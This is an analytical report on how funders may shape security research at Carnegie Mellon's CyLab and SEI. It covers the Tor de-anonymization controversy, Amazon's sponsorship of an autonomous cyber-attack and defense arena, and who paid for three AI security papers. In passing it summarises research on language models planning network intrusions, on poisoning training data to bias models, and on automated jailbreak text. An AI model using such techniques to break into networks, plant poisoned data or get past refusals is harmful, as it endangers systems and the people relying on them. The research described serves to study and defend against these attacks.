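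It is unclear whether CyLab faculty took part in either the incident team or the framework, though they could have advised on both informally. The available evidence supports treating both as the work of the SEI, whose main customer is the Defense Department.

### The Tor case

The most serious public controversy over Carnegie Mellon's security research concerned the SEI, but the university as a whole took much of the blame. It involved Tor, free software that hides its users' locations by routing their internet traffic through volunteers' computers. Dissidents, journalists and people who run illegal markets rely on it.

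In 2014 Alexander Volynkin and Michael McCord, researchers in the SEI's CERT Division, were due to give a talk at Black Hat, a large security conference, on identifying Tor users cheaply. The organizers canceled it in July after the university's lawyers told them that neither Carnegie Mellon nor the SEI had approved the material for release. Later that month the Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains Tor, disclosed that it had removed from its network a group of computers that had apparently spent about five months trying to identify users. It suspected a connection to the canceled talk.

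In November 2015, the technology site Motherboard reported on the prosecution of Brian Farrell, whom the government accused of helping to run the online drug market Silk Road 2.0. According to court filings, information from a "university-based research institute" had helped investigators find Farrell. The Tor Project then alleged that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million to attack Tor's users. It said it had been told of the payment, but it published no document showing one. The FBI called the allegation inaccurate.

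Carnegie Mellon replied a week later but did not directly confirm that it had supplied the information. It described the SEI's role as a federally funded center and said the university sometimes received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) for information about its research. It said it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no funding for doing so, but it did not say who had paid for the research itself.

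In February 2016, Richard Jones, a federal judge in Seattle, refused Farrell's request for more information about the SEI's work. Jones wrote in the order that the SEI had identified Farrell's internet address during research on Tor funded by the Department of Defense. Law enforcement had then obtained the address by subpoena.

The order fits the university's account and weakens the Tor Project's. If the Defense Department had already paid for the research, the FBI didn't need to buy it. But Jones was ruling on what the prosecution had to give Farrell, not investigating the alleged payment, so the order doesn't rule out other payments. Nor does it settle the ethical objection the Tor Project raised, which applies regardless of who paid, that the SEI had exposed large numbers of people who were not suspected of any crime.

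The order connects the research, the funding and the subpoena to the SEI and describes no role for CyLab. Public discussion was less precise. The Tor Project accused Carnegie Mellon, and a December 2015 headline in the online magazine Fusion referred to "the university that broke the Dark Web". Readers who knew CyLab as the university's privacy institute could easily have assumed that its professors were responsible.

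## Do the funders steer CyLab's AI security research?

CyLab's corporate sponsors probably affect which AI security topics grow, mostly by paying for work its researchers already wanted to do. There is much less evidence that they affect the findings. Nearly everything known about these arrangements comes from CyLab, its sponsors or the researchers' own papers, so private pressure on a researcher could easily go unrecorded.

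### What would count as steering?

A funder can influence what researchers study, how they carry out the work, or what they publish.

Showing that money changed a professor's topic requires knowing what the professor planned to study before the sponsor arrived. Drafts of a research agenda from before and after a meeting with the sponsor would be good evidence, as would a list of the proposals CyLab turned down. A match between a company's business and a professor's project is weak evidence because companies look for professors whose work already suits them.

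Influence on methods is easier to see, since researchers have to describe their methods. A company may supply an AI model, data or computing time, or one of its employees may be a co-author. None of this is improper, but it can determine which products the researchers test and how thoroughly.

Sponsors' influence on publication is the hardest kind to detect. The best evidence would be the contracts, which may let a sponsor review a paper before it appears, and any papers that researchers delayed or dropped. A published paper that embarrasses its sponsor shows only that the sponsor didn't stop that paper.

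### Amazon and the Cyber Autonomy Initiative

The Cyber Autonomy Initiative studies AI systems that attack and defend computer networks with little human help. Its co-directors are Lujo Bauer and Vyas Sekar, who also run the Future Enterprise Security Initiative. CyLab announced on September 15, 2026, that Amazon would be a founding sponsor, but doesn't appear to have disclosed how much Amazon is paying.

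The initiative's agenda has four areas: the basic techniques of autonomous attack and defense, cooperation between people and AI systems, the infrastructure that autonomous systems need, and a shared test environment called the Cyber Autonomy Arena. Amazon's advisory role gives it a formal way to influence research topics, but it is not public whether the directors have ever turned down a sponsor's suggestion.

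The arena deserves the most attention because it will produce rankings. It is meant to have complete attack and defense systems compete on realistic networks, whereas most existing security tests cover a single component, such as a firewall, or a single step of an attack. *The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) presented a design that lets developers describe an attacker or defender in general terms and then run it on many networks. The design also includes a standard way to specify the test networks, which take a long time to build by hand. The team already had a leaderboard with initial results.

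Amazon has a commercial interest in how such a leaderboard works. In the announcement, Eli Fisher called for common benchmarks and better ways to measure how difficult a test network is. Fisher was due to discuss Amazon's own autonomous security product at a CyLab event the next day. A company could gain from a test that happens to reward what its product does well, even if nobody falsifies a score. For example, a defender that quickly shuts down suspicious machines would rank higher if the scoring ignored false alarms than if it penalized them heavily.

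CyLab describes the arena as vendor-neutral. It plans to let outside researchers and organizations contribute attacks, defenses, models and datasets, which should help because a rival that suspected a biased test could propose another. The claim of neutrality would be more convincing if CyLab also published who sets the scoring rules and kept sponsors from seeing new test networks before other competitors do. The announcement includes neither measure, though the arena is at an early stage and they may come later.

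The expected open-source release would let outsiders inspect the code and repeat the tests. But it wouldn't affect the researchers' choice of which tools to build, where a sponsor's advice is most likely to matter.

### The 2025 seed round

CyLab's internal awards are a useful comparison because its own faculty chose them. CyLab's list of the 27 projects funded in 2025 includes two projects twice, under different headings, so it has only 25 distinct titles. Either CyLab counted two projects twice or it left two others off the list.

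Twelve of the 25 titles mention AI, language models or foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Judging only by the titles, five are mainly about making AI systems safer or more private, including one on attacks against models that write code. Another five use AI for security work, such as repairing vulnerable software or checking whether wireless equipment complies with security rules. The remaining two concern text analysis and misinformation. None of the 25 titles is about AI systems fighting over a whole network, the subject Amazon later sponsored.

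The headings are more closely tied to sponsors than the committee's makeup would suggest. Six projects come under secure blockchains and four under robotics, both subjects of CyLab initiatives. Ten more come under collaborative capabilities, risk assessment, AI-driven workflow, and "least privilege by design", which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. These four headings loosely resemble the themes of the Future Enterprise Security Initiative. Nokia Bell Labs, one of its sponsors, describes those themes as automated security management, collaborative tools for spotting threats, and trustworthy outsourcing. CyLab's list doesn't link the headings to that initiative, so the connection is a guess. If it is right, 20 of the 25 projects, including nine of the 12 on AI, fit an initiative that has outside sponsors or is looking for them.

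The other five projects come under "other". Three of them are on AI, including one on running encrypted language models on graphics chips, so the committee was willing to fund AI work outside the main headings.

The committee's preference for projects likely to attract government or industry money conflicts with its preference for projects that would be hard to fund elsewhere. The first gives funders influence even if they don't ask for it, because a professor who wants a seed award has a reason to propose something that a company or agency might later buy. The second works against that influence. CyLab did not publish how much weight each preference carried or which projects met which one.

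The titles suggest that both mattered. A project on using language models for wireless compliance audits has obvious commercial customers. "What Can Microarchitectural Weird Machines Do?" has a less obvious buyer, since it is about making a processor compute through side effects that its designers never intended. Still, a defense agency might well fund the second project, and it is hard to tell from a title what reviewers thought.

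Internal priorities and outside money can mix, as they did in robotics. It was one of the round's top priorities, some of the money came from the Carnegie Bosch Institute, and early results would help CyLab find funders for its new robotics initiative. CyLab seems to have picked the subject first and then looked for sponsors, although it presumably had some idea of which subjects sponsors would like.

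### Who pays for the blockchain projects?

The seed round's blockchain projects match a company's interests most clearly, though they are not AI research. Osman Yağan leads one of the six, an analysis of the XRP Ledger, a blockchain closely associated with the payments company Ripple. The project examines the robustness of the ledger's consensus protocol, the procedure by which its computers agree on which transactions are valid.

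Ripple has funded blockchain research at universities for years. *11 More Universities Join $50 Million Blockchain Research Program* (Roberts, 2019) reported that Carnegie Mellon had joined Ripple's program, and Ripple listed it among new partners when the program had 29 schools. The $50 million was for the entire program. It is not known how much Carnegie Mellon received or whether any of Ripple's money paid for Yağan's project.

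The Algorand Foundation, which promotes a different blockchain, is another possible source besides Ripple. Carnegie Mellon University announced it as a founding sponsor of CyLab's Secure Blockchain Initiative. None of the six project titles mentions Algorand. If the foundation's money helped pay for the XRP project, the foundation was supporting work on a competitor's technology, which would be evidence against steering.

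The initiative probably paid for all six. Cunningham (2025), in *CyLab announces third round of Secure Blockchain Initiative funded projects*, reported that six projects received a total of $130,000 that March. The number of projects matches the seed list, so these are most likely the same awards. If so, they averaged about $22,000 each, less than half the average for the other 19 projects on the list, and some of CyLab's "seed funding" was sponsors' money passed on by the initiative.

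Elaine Shi, a co-director of the initiative, is an investigator on another of the six projects, which is about encouraging people to help run decentralized organizations. It is unclear whether Shi had any role in choosing the awards. This kind of overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge proposals are often the people submitting them.

### Who paid for three AI papers?

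The most direct evidence about AI security comes from individual studies. Three well-known ones from Carnegie Mellon had very different funders.

In *Incalmo* (2025), Singer, Lucas and colleagues tested whether language models could plan attacks that spread through networks of 22 to 50 computers. They built software that let a model choose the general steps of an attack while specialized programs carried them out. The system reached important data or machines in 37 of 40 test networks, compared with three for the best earlier system.

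CyLab says the Future Enterprise Security Initiative supported the students who worked on the study. Amazon, Aryaka, Cisco and Nokia Bell Labs have sponsored that initiative, so company money probably paid for some of the work. CyLab also says Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided model credits and advice but did not directly fund the study. One of the six authors, Keane Lucas, worked at Anthropic, which presumably paid for Lucas's time.

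The credits can't have been worth much, because the team spent only about $3,000 on models from all providers combined, far less than it costs to support a doctoral student. Expertise was probably the more valuable contribution, and it affected the methods. An expert at "a leading LLM provider", which the paper does not name, helped write the instructions for the strongest comparison system. OpenAI also influenced the study, because the researchers could not include its newer models, whose safeguards blocked them from carrying out attacks.

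The main comparison used Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, but Singer and colleagues found that the choice of model was not critical to their system's success. That makes the choice less of a concern than it might be in a study comparing companies' products. They also released their code, so other researchers can repeat the tests with different models.

The second study was about poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading or malicious text where AI developers will collect it for training. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. One of the three made models favor particular products or false claims. The fourth attack, which was meant to make models comply with harmful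 requests, did not persist.

Yiming Zhang, the Carnegie Mellon doctoral student who was a co-lead author, had an OpenAI fellowship. Cisco sponsored Zhang and the Carnegie Mellon professor Daphne Ippolito, and another lead author had a fellowship from ETH Zurich's AI center. The researchers acknowledged this support when they published the paper in 2025, but not in the 2024 preprint. It is unclear whether Cisco's money was connected to its CyLab partnership.

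The list of funders omits company ties that may have mattered more. Seven of the eight authors gave Meta or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, including Zhang (Meta) and Ippolito (Google DeepMind). The study also needed a great deal of computing. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 versions of their models, covering five sizes, seven poisoning settings and three stages of training. They did not report who supplied the computers. If one of the companies did, the study may have been impossible without its help, which would give the company more influence than a modest grant would.

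*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an automated way to write text that made chatbots answer requests they should have refused. The work, by a team that included the Carnegie Mellon professors Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, had mostly federal support. The paper credits DARPA, the Air Force and Army research offices, and the National Science Foundation. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing.

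| Study | Money | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues, on network attacks | Future Enterprise Security Initiative, for students | Model credits and advice from Anthropic |
| Zhang and colleagues, on poisoned training data | OpenAI fellowship; Cisco; ETH AI Center fellowship | Source of computing not reported |
| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | DARPA and Air Force Research Laboratory; Army Research Office; National Science Foundation | Computing from the Center for AI Safety |

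Half of the grants that CyLab featured in its 2023–24 review were federal. The table covers only three prominent papers, which are not a representative sample, so it does not show that companies have replaced the government as the main funders of this research.

Defense award numbers include the fiscal year, and the number for the DARPA and Air Force agreement indicates 2015, about seven years before ChatGPT. Unless the agencies later amended the agreement, they can't have asked for attacks on modern chatbots. The researchers apparently had enough freedom to apply an old award to a new problem. A sponsor that takes part in a program's advisory discussions has more opportunity to comment as the work changes.

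All three papers drew attention to weaknesses or dangers in AI companies' products, and all three were made public. The 2023 paper's team told the affected companies its results before publishing, and Singer's team also informed leading model developers. Security researchers commonly do this so that companies can fix a problem, and it doesn't give the companies a veto.

Still, these papers are a fairly easy test of independence, because bad news about AI security is not always bad for the sponsor. Amazon and Cisco sell security products, and evidence that AI can break into networks gives customers a reason to buy them. Anthropic itself publicized the network-attack study, describing it as research with CyLab, and the result fit the company's longstanding warnings about AI risk. A harder test would be whether CyLab published the result if Amazon's own product did badly in the Cyber Autonomy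 Arena.

### Did the researchers choose the topics first?

Faculty can reply that they look for sponsors to support topics they already want to study. The Cyber Autonomy Initiative fits that account well. Singer, Bauer, Sekar and their colleagues presented the arena in April 2026, before CyLab announced Amazon's sponsorship that September. CyLab's 2024–25 review had already described experiments by the same group in which AI attackers faced AI defenders.

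Cisco's explanation for joining CyLab also supports the faculty's side. *Cisco announces strategic partnership with Carnegie Mellon CyLab* (Tkacik, 2021) quotes Ramana Kompella, Cisco's head of research, as saying the company had found teams already "conducting research in areas of strategic interest to Cisco". A Nokia Bell Labs researcher similarly said that the Future Enterprise Security Initiative's agenda matched the company's own research. Both companies seem to have chosen CyLab because its interests were close to theirs.

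However, Amazon's earlier sponsorship weakens the argument from timing. Amazon had also sponsored the initiative that supported the students on the network-attack study, and the arena grew out of that line of work, so Amazon's earlier money may have helped create the project it later sponsored. Sponsors also expect to have some effect. When Cisco joined in 2021, Bauer told Tkacik about being excited to see "how our collaboration will shape the research".

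Both accounts can be true. Suppose a professor has five good ideas and a company offers to pay for one. The professor gives up no independence by accepting, but that idea now gets students, equipment and several years of attention, while the other four may get none. Over a decade, an institute's research could drift toward its sponsors' interests even if every researcher worked only on subjects they chose.

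The researchers also influence the funders. Carnegie Mellon University has used CyLab's studies of autonomous attack and defense to argue that the United States needs to invest in autonomous cyber operations. If Congress or a federal agency agreed, CyLab's researchers would be well placed to apply for the money, and an observer might later conclude that the federal government had set their agenda.

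Topics without an obvious buyer are most at risk, and they depend more on money that CyLab controls. In 2025 its Presidential Fellowships, which cover a year's tuition, went to students including Elijah Bouma-Sims, who studies how scams affect vulnerable people, and Hank Lee, who builds tools to help developers identify privacy risks that AI creates in consumer products. Neither student had to find a company to pay for their project, though one might have been willing to.
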